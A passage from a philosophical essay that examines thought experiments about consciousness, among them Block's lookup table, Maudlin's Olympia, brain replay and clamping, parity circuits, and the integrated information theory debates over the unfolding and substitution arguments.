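All these versions assume that the two circuits keep producing the same outputs. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides points out that they might not if the brain is partly random. Two circuits that follow the same probabilistic rules can start in the same state and soon produce different outputs. Switching between them could then produce a sequence that neither would have produced alone. Aides compares this to alternating the frames of two slightly different videos made by the same random process. Each video looks normal by itself, but a viewer might easily see that something is wrong with the mixture.

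Suppose, for example, that a circuit's output is a number that goes up or down by 1 at random, a hundred times a second. Two copies that start with the same number will typically be about 14 (the square root of 200) apart after one second. Flipping the switch could therefore make the output jump by 14 instead of the usual 1, and the rest of the brain might react to the jump.

Aides quotes Chalmers's 1996 reply to the suggestion that the person might react. Chalmers says that any unusual reaction would imply a functional difference between the circuits, "contrary to their stipulated isomorphism". This reply isn't quite enough, because the circuits can follow identical rules and still be in different states. The surgeons could fix this by copying the active circuit's state to the other circuit just before each flip. Van Heuveln and colleagues already include a similar matching step in their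 version.

The noise is also not specific to silicon. Switching between two living circuits with independent noise would cause the same jumps, so a person who noticed a jump would be noticing a mismatch in signals, not a change from red to blue. Aides concedes that people might not notice even the mismatch, since tinnitus and the visual noise people see with their eyes closed already seem like a random mixture. His objection therefore shows that Chalmers needs to synchronize the circuits, but it doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

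### If losing color changed behavior

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, argues that experience couldn't change while behavior stays the same, a possibility everyone so far has allowed, at least for the sake of argument. He imagines replacing the brain region responsible for color perception with an ordinary computer circuit that has the same inputs and outputs. When shown a red object and a green one and asked which is green, the person still chooses correctly, because the brain still processes the information, but no longer sees the colors. The choice should seem like a gut feeling. People generally know whether they are choosing by what they consciously see or by a hunch, so Brownstein expects the loss to affect behavior. Yet the circuit was supposed to leave behavior unchanged. He takes this contradiction as evidence that qualia have physical effects, and suggests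 that they influence which of the outcomes allowed by quantum mechanics occurs.

Brownstein assumes that an ordinary circuit isn't conscious and can't contribute to the person's experience of color. He also takes it as evident that removing the experience would change what the person does. Chalmers would reject the first assumption, and Harnad's objection counts against the second. Brownstein and Chalmers both find it incredible that color experience could vanish without the person being able to tell, but Chalmers concludes that the experience would stay, while Brownstein concludes that the person would behave differently.

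Brownstein's conclusion has the advantage that an experiment could count against it. If surgeons installed such a circuit and the person went on describing colors exactly as before, Brownstein would have to give up either the claim that the circuit removes the experience or the claim that losing the experience affects behavior. But if he is right, the chip in Chalmers's argument could never be a full functional isomorph of the neurons, and we could learn nothing from the argument about what happens when real chips replace real neurons.

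### A cart with two steering systems

Suppose the parts cart has both the guide wheels that follow a steel rail and the inertial sensors with a stored map. Every five seconds, a switch either lifts the guide wheels so that the computer steers, or lowers them so that the rail does. The computer corrects its estimates of position and speed whenever the rail takes over. With the accelerometer bias used earlier, 0.001 m/s², the cart drifts about 1.25 centimeters during each five-second turn under the computer. Its path over the yard therefore looks the same throughout, even though every flip of the switch changes whether the rail is guiding it.

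This supports Harnad because it shows that an output can stay steady while the process behind it changes. The cart's smooth path doesn't show that the rail guided it the whole way, because being guided by the rail depends on how the path is produced. If experience likewise depends on how the brain produces its outputs, a person's steady reports don't show that their experience was steady.

The rail and the inertial system are not functional isomorphs, though. If someone moved the rail a meter to the left, the cart would follow it for five seconds and then head back toward the old line, so anyone watching would discover the switch. Chalmers's two circuits would respond the same way to every such test. A closer parallel would switch between the steel rail and the row of small machines that imitates it, which would change only what pushes the cart.

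The parallel also leaves out the person, who in Chalmers's argument is paying attention to the very experience that is supposed to change. Nothing in the cart detects what is steering it, so it isn't surprising that the cart doesn't register the change. We could add a lamp that lights up when a contact on the guide wheels touches the rail. It would go on and off with the switch, but the two steering systems would then have different outputs, because only one would light the lamp. To make them match, a designer would have the computer light the lamp too. The lamp would then stay on for the whole trip and incorrectly indicate contact with the rail half the time, as anyone who knew the wiring would expect.

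A critic can say that the person's judgment "I still see red" is like that lamp, since it depends on signals that both circuits send. Chalmers can answer that people don't seem to learn about their own pains and colors by reading a signal, the way an engineer learns about the rail from a lamp. When someone attends to a headache, the headache itself seems present to them, which is why an unnoticed change seems so hard to believe. Nothing in the cart has that relation to its steering, so we can't use the example to decide whether a person could be as wrong as the lamp.

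## Lookup tables, recordings and forced replay

Chalmers's chips change what a brain is made of but keep its causal organization. Some other thought experiments keep a person's words, or even the firing of every neuron, but remove the process that produced them, much as the playback cart followed its path without sensing anything.

### Block's table of conversations

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that something could reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it without being intelligent. His example is a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up every reply.

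People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers writes out every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps giving that party the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next line, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. In a smaller version, the programmers store only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The conversations then form a tree, and the machine follows one path through it.

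The table grows very fast as the conversation gets longer. Block cites an old estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller because only the judge's 50 sentences vary freely, but it still needs 10¹⁵ replies for the first exchange, 10³⁰ for the second and 10¹⁹⁵ for the thirteenth. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom. Even if each reply took up only one cubic Planck length, the replies for the thirteenth exchange would not fit in the observable universe.

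Block is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, so nobody has to build the machine. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun earlier and stored it. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent, although the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions before replying. He also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

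Unlike a recording, Block's machine uses its input at every turn. During an hour of typed conversation, it can reply as Aunt Bertha would have to whatever anyone typed. It is output equivalent to her over that range, but between remarks it only searches for its next line. Since it shares so little of her causal organization, Chalmers can agree with Block about it.

McDermott thinks Block dismisses the table too quickly. If a computer model of a person's mind is possible, a program could convert it into a table automatically, just as programmers speed up software by storing results in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table. But the conversion preserves only what the model would say, and removes the interactions among its parts that led to each reply. Block and the behaviorists disagree about whether a mind would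 survive that change, so calling the table an optimized program doesn't settle the question.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

Block's machine reproduces a person's words but none of the brain activity behind them. *The Story of a Brain* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a case where the brain activity is preserved. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends move his brain into a nutrient bath and attach a machine that makes its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. The friends believe that an experience either is a pattern of neural firing or results from one. Then a drunk watchman puts his arm in the bath and splits the brain in two.

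The scientists consider connecting the halves with wires or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late and garble the pattern. One of them suggests instead fitting each half with a cartridge programmed in advance to play the impulses the other half would have sent. Each half then fires exactly as it would have in a whole brain, and the two can be in different laboratories. Because neither half now affects the other, the scientists stop running them at the same time. Their successors keep dividing the brain until, ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant.

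At each stage someone objects that the project may have dropped a condition that experience requires. Cassander, the first to object, mentions the closeness of the two halves, their causal connection and their timing. His colleagues always answer that the neurons cannot register the difference, and that a mouth connected to the pieces would report the same experiences as before.

An attendant called Spoilar finally argues that if a neuron's location and neighbors don't matter, one neuron can replace all others of its type. A single firing of each type would then be enough for every possible experience, and neurons of every type are already firing in the attendants' own heads. But if so little physical activity is enough for any experience, nobody's experience is good evidence about the physical world, and that includes the evidence about brains that led to the project. Zuboff ends the story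 with the project collapsing and doesn't say which of Cassander's conditions to restore.

Chalmers has a principled reason to stop at the cartridges. Fast enough wires would have preserved the brain's causal organization, because the firing in one half would still have depended on the firing in the other. The cartridges remove that dependence, so if the left half had fired differently, the right half would still have followed its program. Someone who thinks only the pattern of firing matters doesn't have this reason to stop there.

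### Maudlin's Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, raises a similar problem for the view that consciousness comes from running the right program. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. **Supervenience.** What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. Adding an inert object that doesn't interact with the system makes no difference.
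2. **Sufficiency.** For any conscious state, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input will be in that state.
3. **Necessity.** A system can be conscious only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.

A computational theory of consciousness must treat computation as both sufficient and necessary for consciousness. Maudlin considers supervenience nearly inescapable, partly because a toothache seems to exist entirely at the time someone feels it.

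His first machine, Klara, is a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and changes marks on a tape by following a table of rules. Klara's tape is a set of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose running a certain program on a certain tape gives Klara a toothache.

Maudlin's second machine, Olympia, reproduces only that run. Its builders find out in advance which trough Klara uses at each step and what happens there, and they set out troughs in that order. A mechanical arm then moves along the row, making the recorded changes in a fixed sequence. Because the sequence is fixed, almost nothing goes on in Olympia, and it would do much the same whatever the tape had contained, so it seems to perform a trivial computation at best.

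The builders can restore Olympia's missing responses without changing what it does on this tape. Beside each step they put a copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would have reached by then. If the tape differs from the expected one at some step, a trigger stops the arm and that step's copy takes over. On the original tape, none of the copies moves. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls the restored ability to respond correctly to arbitrary inputs "counterfactual sensitivity".

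The two lamps that copied a crude steam engine can show the same thing on a small scale. Under a light load, the relays take the lamps through four combinations in a fixed order. A clock could light them in that order without the relays, but the lamps would no longer respond to the load. Suppose the relays are then restored, with a contact that stops the clock and starts the relays if the load becomes heavy. The device again follows all eight entries of the engine's table, but only the clock operates while the load stays light.

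The contradiction then follows. Olympia with its standby copies responds correctly to every tape, so it runs Klara's program, and by sufficiency it has a toothache. The copies do nothing, so by supervenience Olympia would have the same toothache without them. But without them it would perform only a trivial computation, so by necessity it would have no toothache.

A computational theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If the standby copies matter, machinery that never moves makes the difference between having a toothache and not having one. If they don't matter, an arm moving along a row of troughs is enough for a toothache, and running the right program no longer explains it. Maudlin concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible. He doesn't rely on the intuition that water can't feel pain, and says he finds it just as hard to understand how impulses in neurons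 could give rise to a toothache.

One weak point is that the standby copies aren't completely inert. Each trigger has to sense the tape to detect a difference, so it interacts with Olympia even when nothing is wrong. Supervenience is most convincing for objects that are causally cut off. Still, it would be strange for a toothache to depend on a sensor that detects nothing unusual.

Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), replies that Olympia isn't computing, because a computation's input has to be an active cause of it, and Olympia's input isn't. The same seems true when the standby copies are attached, because they stay still and the arm moves as before. If so, neither version of Olympia is running Klara's program, and the contradiction disappears. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also defends computational theories, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the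 difference between an algorithm and the computations that carry it out.

### Replaying a whole brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum retell Zuboff's story with extrapolated versions of real laboratory methods. They start from the hypothesis that consciousness results from neurons firing, and ask at each stage whether the person is still conscious.

1. **Record.** A woman looks at a screen and presses a button when she consciously sees a green light. Equipment records every spike, or electrical impulse, in every neuron of her brain.
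2. **Replay.** The equipment clamps each neuron's voltage to its recorded values and overrides any influence from other neurons. Her motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button again. If a spike in one neuron originally caused a spike in another, both still occur at the right times, but now the equipment causes both.
3. **Disconnect.** A flash of light blocks genetically altered receptors at all the synapses, so no neuron can affect another. The firing doesn't change, because the equipment was already controlling it.
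4. **Cut.** Surgeons cut out her visual cortex, first leaving it in place and then taking it away, while the equipment keeps replaying the spikes in every neuron. Further cuts eventually leave single neurons scattered far apart.

If she sees green at every stage, then a scattered set of neurons can be conscious, but if the experience stops at some stage, something other than the firing of neurons must make the difference. It is hard to accept the replay and then object to the disconnection, because the neurons already stop influencing one another during the replay.

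Gidon and colleagues find that many theories of consciousness do not rule out consciousness in the scattered brain. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a person is conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the equipment could replay that pattern of broadcasting. Integrated information theory (IIT), by contrast, implies that the woman loses consciousness as soon as the replay starts, because it measures consciousness by all the ways neurons could affect one another, and the replay overrides those effects.

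The replay also complicates the comparison with hearts and stomachs. A simulated heart pumps no blood, but if equipment replayed the recorded activity of every cell in a real heart, the heart would pump even though its cells no longer influenced one another. Gidon and colleagues ask why a brain should be different. Unlike Chalmers's chips, the replay keeps the living cells and their voltages but removes the cells' influence on one another. This gives someone who thinks experience resembles digestion some reason to think it survives the replay, and someone who thinks it depends on causal organization a reason to think it doesn't.

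Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants might provide clues about whether experience requires neurons to affect one another. If it does, controlling more of the visual cortex with electrodes could at some point reduce the wearer's visual experience. But if the electrodes produced the right firing, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as in normal sight, so the wearer would report seeing normally whether or not the experience had shrunk.

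### A clamp that injects no current

A replay that overrides the neurons stops them from causing one another's spikes and from firing in any other pattern. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, used a computer simulation to separate these two effects. They wanted a case in which the input still causes the activity but the neurons cannot fire in any other pattern, which matters for Barnes's reply to Maudlin.

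Gidon and colleagues simulate a visual cortex with five identical neurons in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it. A light sensor controls two input nodes. Green light turns on both nodes, which make two of the neurons fire, and these set off the other three. Red or blue light turns on only one node, so only one neuron fires. The researchers ask readers to suppose that the response to green light is an experience of green, or to substitute whatever larger computation they think would be such an experience, since the paper doesn't claim that five neurons are conscious.

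The voltage of all five neurons was recorded under green light, and all five were then clamped to the recording. The clamp measures each neuron's voltage, compares it with the recorded value and injects current only if the two differ. With no light, the clamp supplied the current that the input nodes would have. With red light, it made up for the one missing input. In both cases, all five neurons fired as they had under green light.

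With green light, the clamp had nothing to correct and injected no current. The light made the neurons fire and they triggered one another, just as they would have with the clamp off. But with the clamp on, the network could no longer respond differently to red light. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because in this case it removes only what would have happened under other conditions. They reason that if experience depends on computation, switching the clamp on should change or even abolish the experience, even though the neurons fire exactly as they would have without it. They see this as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation.

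They compare the clamp to a device in a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man named Jones decides to do something wrong. He doesn't know that a device in his brain would make him do it if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays inactive, and Frankfurt concluded that Jones is still responsible. If an unused device doesn't affect Jones's responsibility, it seems odd that an unused clamp should affect whether its subject is conscious.

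The simulation shows that the case is coherent, but it gives no evidence about experience. The demonstration works partly because the model neurons respond to green light in exactly the same way every time, whereas living neurons are noisy. In a real brain, the clamp would constantly have to cancel the new noise and put the recorded noise back, as Gidon and colleagues recognize, so it would never be idle for long. This limits what we can conclude from the case about actual brains, but it doesn't help a computational theory much, because such a theory also covers machines without noise.

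### The branches not taken

The main reply to all these cases is that causal organization, as Chalmers defines it, includes what would have happened with other inputs. A replayed brain fails this requirement even though every neuron fires at the right time. Block's table gives the right outputs for other inputs but has the wrong internal parts.

| Case | Same outputs on the actual run | Same outputs for other inputs | Parts affect one another as in the original |
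|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table | Yes | Yes, for an hour | No |
| Zuboff's separated neurons | Yes, with a mouth attached | No | No |
| Olympia alone | Yes | No | No |
| Olympia with standby copies | Yes | Yes | Not unless a copy takes over |
| Replay that overrides the neurons | Yes | No | No |
| Feedback clamp, green light | Yes | No | Yes, on this run |
| Chalmers's chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

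Chalmers already needs the counterfactual requirement to answer Putnam's argument about the wall, so it isn't an ad hoc response to replay. Klein (2019) relates Maudlin's argument to "exploding implementation" arguments of this kind, in which far too many objects end up running programs. A computational theorist who gives up the requirement in order to count Olympia as conscious will have trouble denying that the wall runs programs too.

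In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (2002), the computer scientist Mark Bishop used Chalmers's method of small steps to argue against this reply. Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs, and that engineers know all its inputs for the next minute. One at a time, they replace each branch in the program with the single step that the known inputs will lead to. After every change, the robot still goes through the same states during that minute, and in the end it is just stepping through a fixed list.

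If the robot's experience is different at the end, the engineers changed it by deleting branches the robot was never going to use. Bishop thinks unused branches can't affect a system's current experience. But if the experience is the same, a fixed list of states is enough to produce it, and we can use Putnam's method to find such a list in any wall. Bishop concludes that running a program can't be what produces experience.

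Chalmers can answer that each deletion removes a causal connection, so the robots in Bishop's series aren't functional isomorphs on his account of organization. A law that ties experience to organization therefore allows their experience to change. An unused branch is also a physical part of the system. In the device with the lamps, for example, it is a relay that would move if the load became heavy, and an engineer has to disconnect it to delete the branch. Experience would then depend on how a system is built as well as on what it does during a particular minute.

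This answer conflicts with Maudlin's supervenience claim, which says that consciousness depends only on a system's physical activity. IIT conflicts with it too. According to Gidon and colleagues, IIT implies that a brain could be highly conscious while all its neurons were silent, provided they could still affect one another.

The feedback clamp is a different kind of case, because nobody disconnects or rebuilds the neurons. The clamp is only set up to prevent some of their effects, just as thick padding keeps a dropped wine glass from breaking without making the glass itself less fragile. A functionalist can therefore draw the system's boundary around the neurons and say that their organization, and so the experience, is the same whether the clamp is on or off, as long as it injects no current.

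Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system because it limits which states the system can reach. But they also say that glasses that make everything look green don't change the computation behind the experience of green, even though the glasses also keep the cortex from reaching its response to red. The clamp acts on the cortical neurons, while the glasses act on their input, so the paradox depends on a choice about where the system ends.

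Moving the boundary doesn't answer Bishop's argument, because his engineers alter the robot itself. Chalmers has to accept that two robots could do exactly the same things for a minute, inside and out, and that only one of them might be in pain because of wiring that neither of them used. People who find this unbelievable could say instead that experience depends on activity alone, but then they need another way to avoid concluding that Zuboff's scattered neurons have experiences.

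They might require the parts to actually cause one another's activity. This would exclude Zuboff's cartridges and the overriding replay but include the neurons under the idle clamp. But many philosophers explain causation by what would have happened otherwise. On their view, saying that one neuron made another fire means roughly that the second wouldn't have fired without the first. Gidon and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on a mechanistic account, which explains causation by the physical process that connects two events.

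### Why the replacement arguments don't cover replay

The fading and dancing qualia arguments don't apply to the replayed brain. Both arguments concern functional isomorphs, and a recording isn't one, even though it produces the same spikes and the same button press.

Suppose surgeons replace the woman's neurons one at a time with devices that play back the recorded spikes. Halfway through, she still behaves as she did during the original minute, as long as her surroundings are the same too. But if a door slams, her living neurons will respond to the noise while the devices keep playing the recording. She may be unable to think about the noise, turn toward it or describe it. She would fail the first test that wasn't in the recording, whereas Joe, the half-silicon basketball fan, would pass every test that the original fan would. It would therefore be much less surprising if she were wrong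 about what she was experiencing than if Joe were.

The dancing qualia argument fails for replay, for a related reason. Suppose someone switches the woman's whole brain from normal activity to overriding replay and back while she looks at the green light. She reports no change. But during the replay, she would also have reported a green light if the screen had turned red or the building had caught fire. The argument requires someone who can notice a change, but no new event can affect her judgments during the replay. Her steady report therefore gives us no reason to think that her experience is steady. Zuboff's scientists made this mistake when they appealed to what a connected mouth would say, because the mouth would say whatever their program made it say.

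The feedback clamp is a more awkward case for Chalmers. Suppose the woman's neurons have no noise, so the clamp never injects any current, and someone switches it on and off while she watches the green light. Her brain still does everything it normally does when she pays attention and makes judgments. If her experience disappeared whenever the clamp was on, it would come and go without her noticing, which is close to what Chalmers finds incredible in the dancing qualia case. He can reply that she isn't a functional isomorph of her ordinary self while the clamp is on, so his argument doesn't apply. But it would be more natural for him to leave the clamp outside the system's boundary, as in the comparison with the padded glass. Her organization would then stay the same throughout, and so would her experience.

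## Same input and output, different internal wiring

A recording fails when the input changes, and Block's table of conversations would be too large to fit in the universe. A more practical replacement responds correctly to every input in a stated range, but its parts affect one another in a different pattern from the original's.

### Two parity circuits

A parity circuit outputs 1 if it has received an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number. Suppose four bits arrive, one per clock tick. Two different circuits can do this job using the same two kinds of parts, gates and delays. A gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A delay outputs what it received one tick earlier, and every delay starts by outputting 0.

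The feedback circuit has one gate and one delay. Each new bit enters one input of the gate. The gate's output is the circuit's output, and it also goes through the delay to the gate's other input. The circuit therefore compares each new bit with its own previous output.

The one-way circuit has three delays in a row and three gates. The delays hold back the earlier bits so all four reach the gates at once. One gate compares the first two bits, another compares the last two, and the third compares the two results. No signal returns to a part it has already passed through.

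| Bits, in order | Feedback circuit: gate's output at each tick | One-way circuit: results for first pair and last pair | Final answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 (even) |
| 1111 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 (even) |
| 0001 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 (odd) |

The circuits produce the same output for all 16 four-bit sequences. Their outputs also match after one, two and three bits, because the delays in the one-way circuit fill the empty places with 0s. So they are output equivalent for any sequence of up to four bits.

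An engineer can still tell the two circuits apart by interfering with their parts. Suppose the bits 1011 arrive and a fault reverses the answering gate's output at the second tick only. The correct answers are 1, 1, 0, 1. The one-way circuit gives 1, 0, 0, 1, with one mistake. The feedback circuit gives 1, 0, 1, 0, because it compares each later bit with the previous answer, which is already wrong.

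A fifth input bit can also make the circuits' outputs differ. After 10000, the feedback circuit outputs 1, but the one-way circuit no longer stores the first bit and outputs 0. To match the feedback circuit for *n* bits, a one-way circuit of this design needs *n* − 1 delays and *n* − 1 gates. At a hundred bits per second, an hour's input would require 359,999 of each, while the feedback circuit would still need only one of each.

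### Why IIT rules out one-way networks

In neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), this kind of wiring determines whether a system is conscious. Its defenders start from features they think every experience has, such as being a single whole, and translate them into requirements for a physical system. To be conscious, a set of parts must do something together that its pieces don't do separately.

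*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains how the theory measures this. A system's present state carries information about its past and future states because it narrows down what they could be. Cutting the system in two can destroy some of this information. The system's integrated information, φ (phi), is the amount lost under the cut that destroys the least. Roughly, a *complex* is a set of parts with more integrated information than any set that overlaps it, and according to the theory, only complexes are conscious.

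In a one-way network, later parts never affect earlier ones, so a cut that blocks only influence in that direction changes nothing, and φ is zero. IIT therefore implies that no purely one-way network is conscious, no matter how intelligently it behaves.

Some feedback isn't enough to make a whole system conscious, though. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three tollbooth counters that open a gate after eight coins. Each has three on-off units that step through the same cycle of eight states, and only the connections between the units differ. The first two counters are each a single complex, but their causal structures score 21.01 and 3.64 on the theory's measure of richness. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the counter splits into two minor complexes.

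IIT therefore requires the parts to act on one another in the right way, not just to produce the same outputs or even the same sequence of overall states.

### Simulated brains and silicon brains

A program that models a brain has feedback wherever the brain does, but this feedback is in the software. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to the hardware instead. They conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behavior, possibly by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

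The argument uses systems small enough to analyze completely. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares a system of four logic gates with a simple 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four gates form a single whole. The computer gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but as a whole it has no integrated information. It breaks up into small groups of gates whose causal structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

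Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, suspect that a full-sized computer would break up in the same way, because each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer running it. This resembles Harnad's example of simulated planets, but Tononi and Koch use IIT to identify a physical property that a simulation lacks, which Harnad couldn't do.

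IIT doesn't require living cells. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. It is less clear whether Chalmers's chips would qualify. He counts a chip as a single part if it does one neuron's job. IIT instead requires analyzing the system at the grain, or level of detail, where integrated information is greatest. If each chip is a tiny digital computer, that grain could be a few transistors inside one chip, and the network of chips wouldn't count as a whole. Chalmers and IIT's defenders agree that material doesn't matter in itself, but they could disagree about whether Robot, the all-silicon system in his argument, is conscious.

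### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against IIT on the grounds that one-way networks can reproduce the input and output of feedback networks. In a thought experiment, surgeons replace the feedback-rich part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a one-way implant. The implant turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes, so the rest of her brain works as it did. She still says that she enjoys the sound of the rain, and her hearing tests give the same results as before. But the causal structure inside her head is very different, so IIT's defenders would have to say that her experience could be different too.

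The general argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that ultimately rest on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a one-way network with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Measurements of the inside can't show by themselves which system is conscious, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

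Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT and theories of its type are either false or unscientific. If IIT's defenders accept that the one-way network is conscious, their theory is false, and if they deny it, no experiment could support them.

Stimulating the brain directly doesn't avoid the problem, because Doerig and colleagues count a pulse from an electrode as another input. In the parity example, the one-way circuit can reproduce the feedback circuit's string of wrong answers when a fault occurs, but it needs an additional input that carries the fault signal, with its own delays and gates. A wider range of tests requires a larger one-way network, but for any finite range of tests on such a circuit, some one-way network gives the same results.

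A designer can also add a component with very high integrated information to a one-way network, followed by another that cancels its effect on the output. The network behaves as before, but IIT implies that it is now conscious. Doerig and colleagues describe a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

They don't deny that high φ might be a good sign of consciousness in people. Feedback usually lets a network do the same work with fewer neurons, and a brain has to fit inside a skull, so brains might have high φ even if consciousness doesn't depend on it. Moon and Pae raise a related difficulty for IIT. If an unconscious system could do everything a conscious one does, it is unclear how experience could have helped our ancestors survive.

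Doerig and colleagues exempt theories that define consciousness by a function from the unfolding argument. For example, a one-way network can do the broadcasting that global workspace theory requires by copying information from layer to layer while other processes read it. Some theories could be exempt or not, depending on how they are interpreted. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback, can refer either to feedback in an abstract algorithm or to physical feedback between parts. The unfolding argument is a problem for the physical version.

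### Testing IIT on people

Defenders of IIT reply that the theory starts from experience, not behavior. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes an early reply in which they say we can fairly use what we know about the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with an unfamiliar machine. Albantakis (2025) says in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that any theory of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. A theory that explains the human evidence well can then guide our judgments about other systems.

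She gives examples of such evidence. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem to contribute to experience. IIT attributes this to the cerebellum's separate modules and mostly one-way connections. Consciousness also fades in deep sleep, when cortical neurons stop affecting one another effectively. These observations could have counted against IIT, so the unfolding argument doesn't show that human experiments are irrelevant to IIT. A machine with only one-way connections could give the same reports as people do when asleep and awake, but that wouldn't change what happens in human brains.

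The predictions that set IIT apart from theories about neural activity are hard to test through people's reports. One is that silent neurons can contribute to experience, unless they are permanently fixed in the "off" state. Albantakis says researchers are now testing this. But suppose a drug disables neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. Their neighbors receive the same signals as before, so the person says the same things whether or not the experience has changed. The person's report could differ only if the drug also changed the firing of some neurons involved in speech, and a critic could then attribute the result to that change in activity.

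*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) adds that IIT undermines its own starting point. If experience and reports can be so completely disconnected, it argues, we can't trust the reports about experience on which IIT's basic principles rest. A defender could answer that the two are disconnected only in unusual systems and match in ordinary brains, much as Schwitzgebel's skeptics said about Joe, the half-silicon basketball fan. That answer is consistent, but someone who doesn't already accept IIT has no reason to accept its account of which systems' reports match their experience.

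The woman's reports don't show that her implant is conscious either, because IIT's defenders and opponents expect the same reports. So the unfolding argument shows that nobody can settle the matter by asking her. It supports a theory based on function only if we have already decided to trust reports from a one-way system as much as reports from an ordinary brain.

### The substitution argument

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) generalized the argument beyond feedback. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers *infer* what someone is experiencing from reports or behavior, and use the theory to *predict* the experience from data about what is happening inside the person. If the two don't match, that counts against the theory.

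If the system is replaced with one that works differently inside but gives the same reports, the inference drawn from those reports stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference. When such a substitution is always possible, either all the inferences are wrong or the theory is already false. But no experiment could count against a theory whose predictions always change together with the reports, such as "whatever acts conscious is conscious."

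Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that changing the inside of a system doesn't always change what a theory predicts. After the bits 1 and 0, the delay in the feedback parity circuit holds a single 1, while the one-way circuit's delays hold both bits separately. Both states play the same role, "odd so far", because the two circuits will give the same answers whatever bits come next. Ganesh calls a theory "Level-1" functionalism if its predictions depend only on such roles. He proves that substitutions that preserve inputs and outputs can't change the predictions of such a theory.

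In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) rejects replies of this kind because they make a theory trivial. If a theory's predictions must change exactly when the reports do, experiments can't test them. Ganesh had tried to avoid this problem by pointing out that a system's output usually carries less information than its functional state. For example, a tollbooth gate stays closed after three coins and after five, so a theory could assign a different experience to each state.

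But anyone can add coins until the gate opens and work out how many the counter had already received. If researchers base their inferences on everything a system *would* do, those inferences determine its functional state, and Hoel's objection succeeds. In practice, they use only the answers someone actually gives in an experiment, so Ganesh's theories can still make predictions that go beyond the evidence.

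Some functionalists could still face the objection to IIT despite Ganesh's proof. Chalmers describes causal organization part by part, which is the finer kind of description that Ganesh calls "Level-2". His principle is only that the same organization guarantees the same experience, so it doesn't settle what the woman with the implant hears. If he also claimed that she hears nothing because her organization has changed, he would face the same objection as IIT.

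Hoel thinks theories that tie consciousness to continual learning can avoid both problems. He cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed one-way network can't serve as a general substitute for a feedback network whose connections change with experience. Whether this works seems to depend on what information the fixed network receives. Learning lets earlier inputs affect later outputs, but over a limited period, a large enough one-way network could receive the whole history of inputs, as the parity circuit receives all four bits, and produce the same outputs as the learning network. A network that covered a human lifetime would be far too large to build, but the unfolding argument doesn't depend on size.

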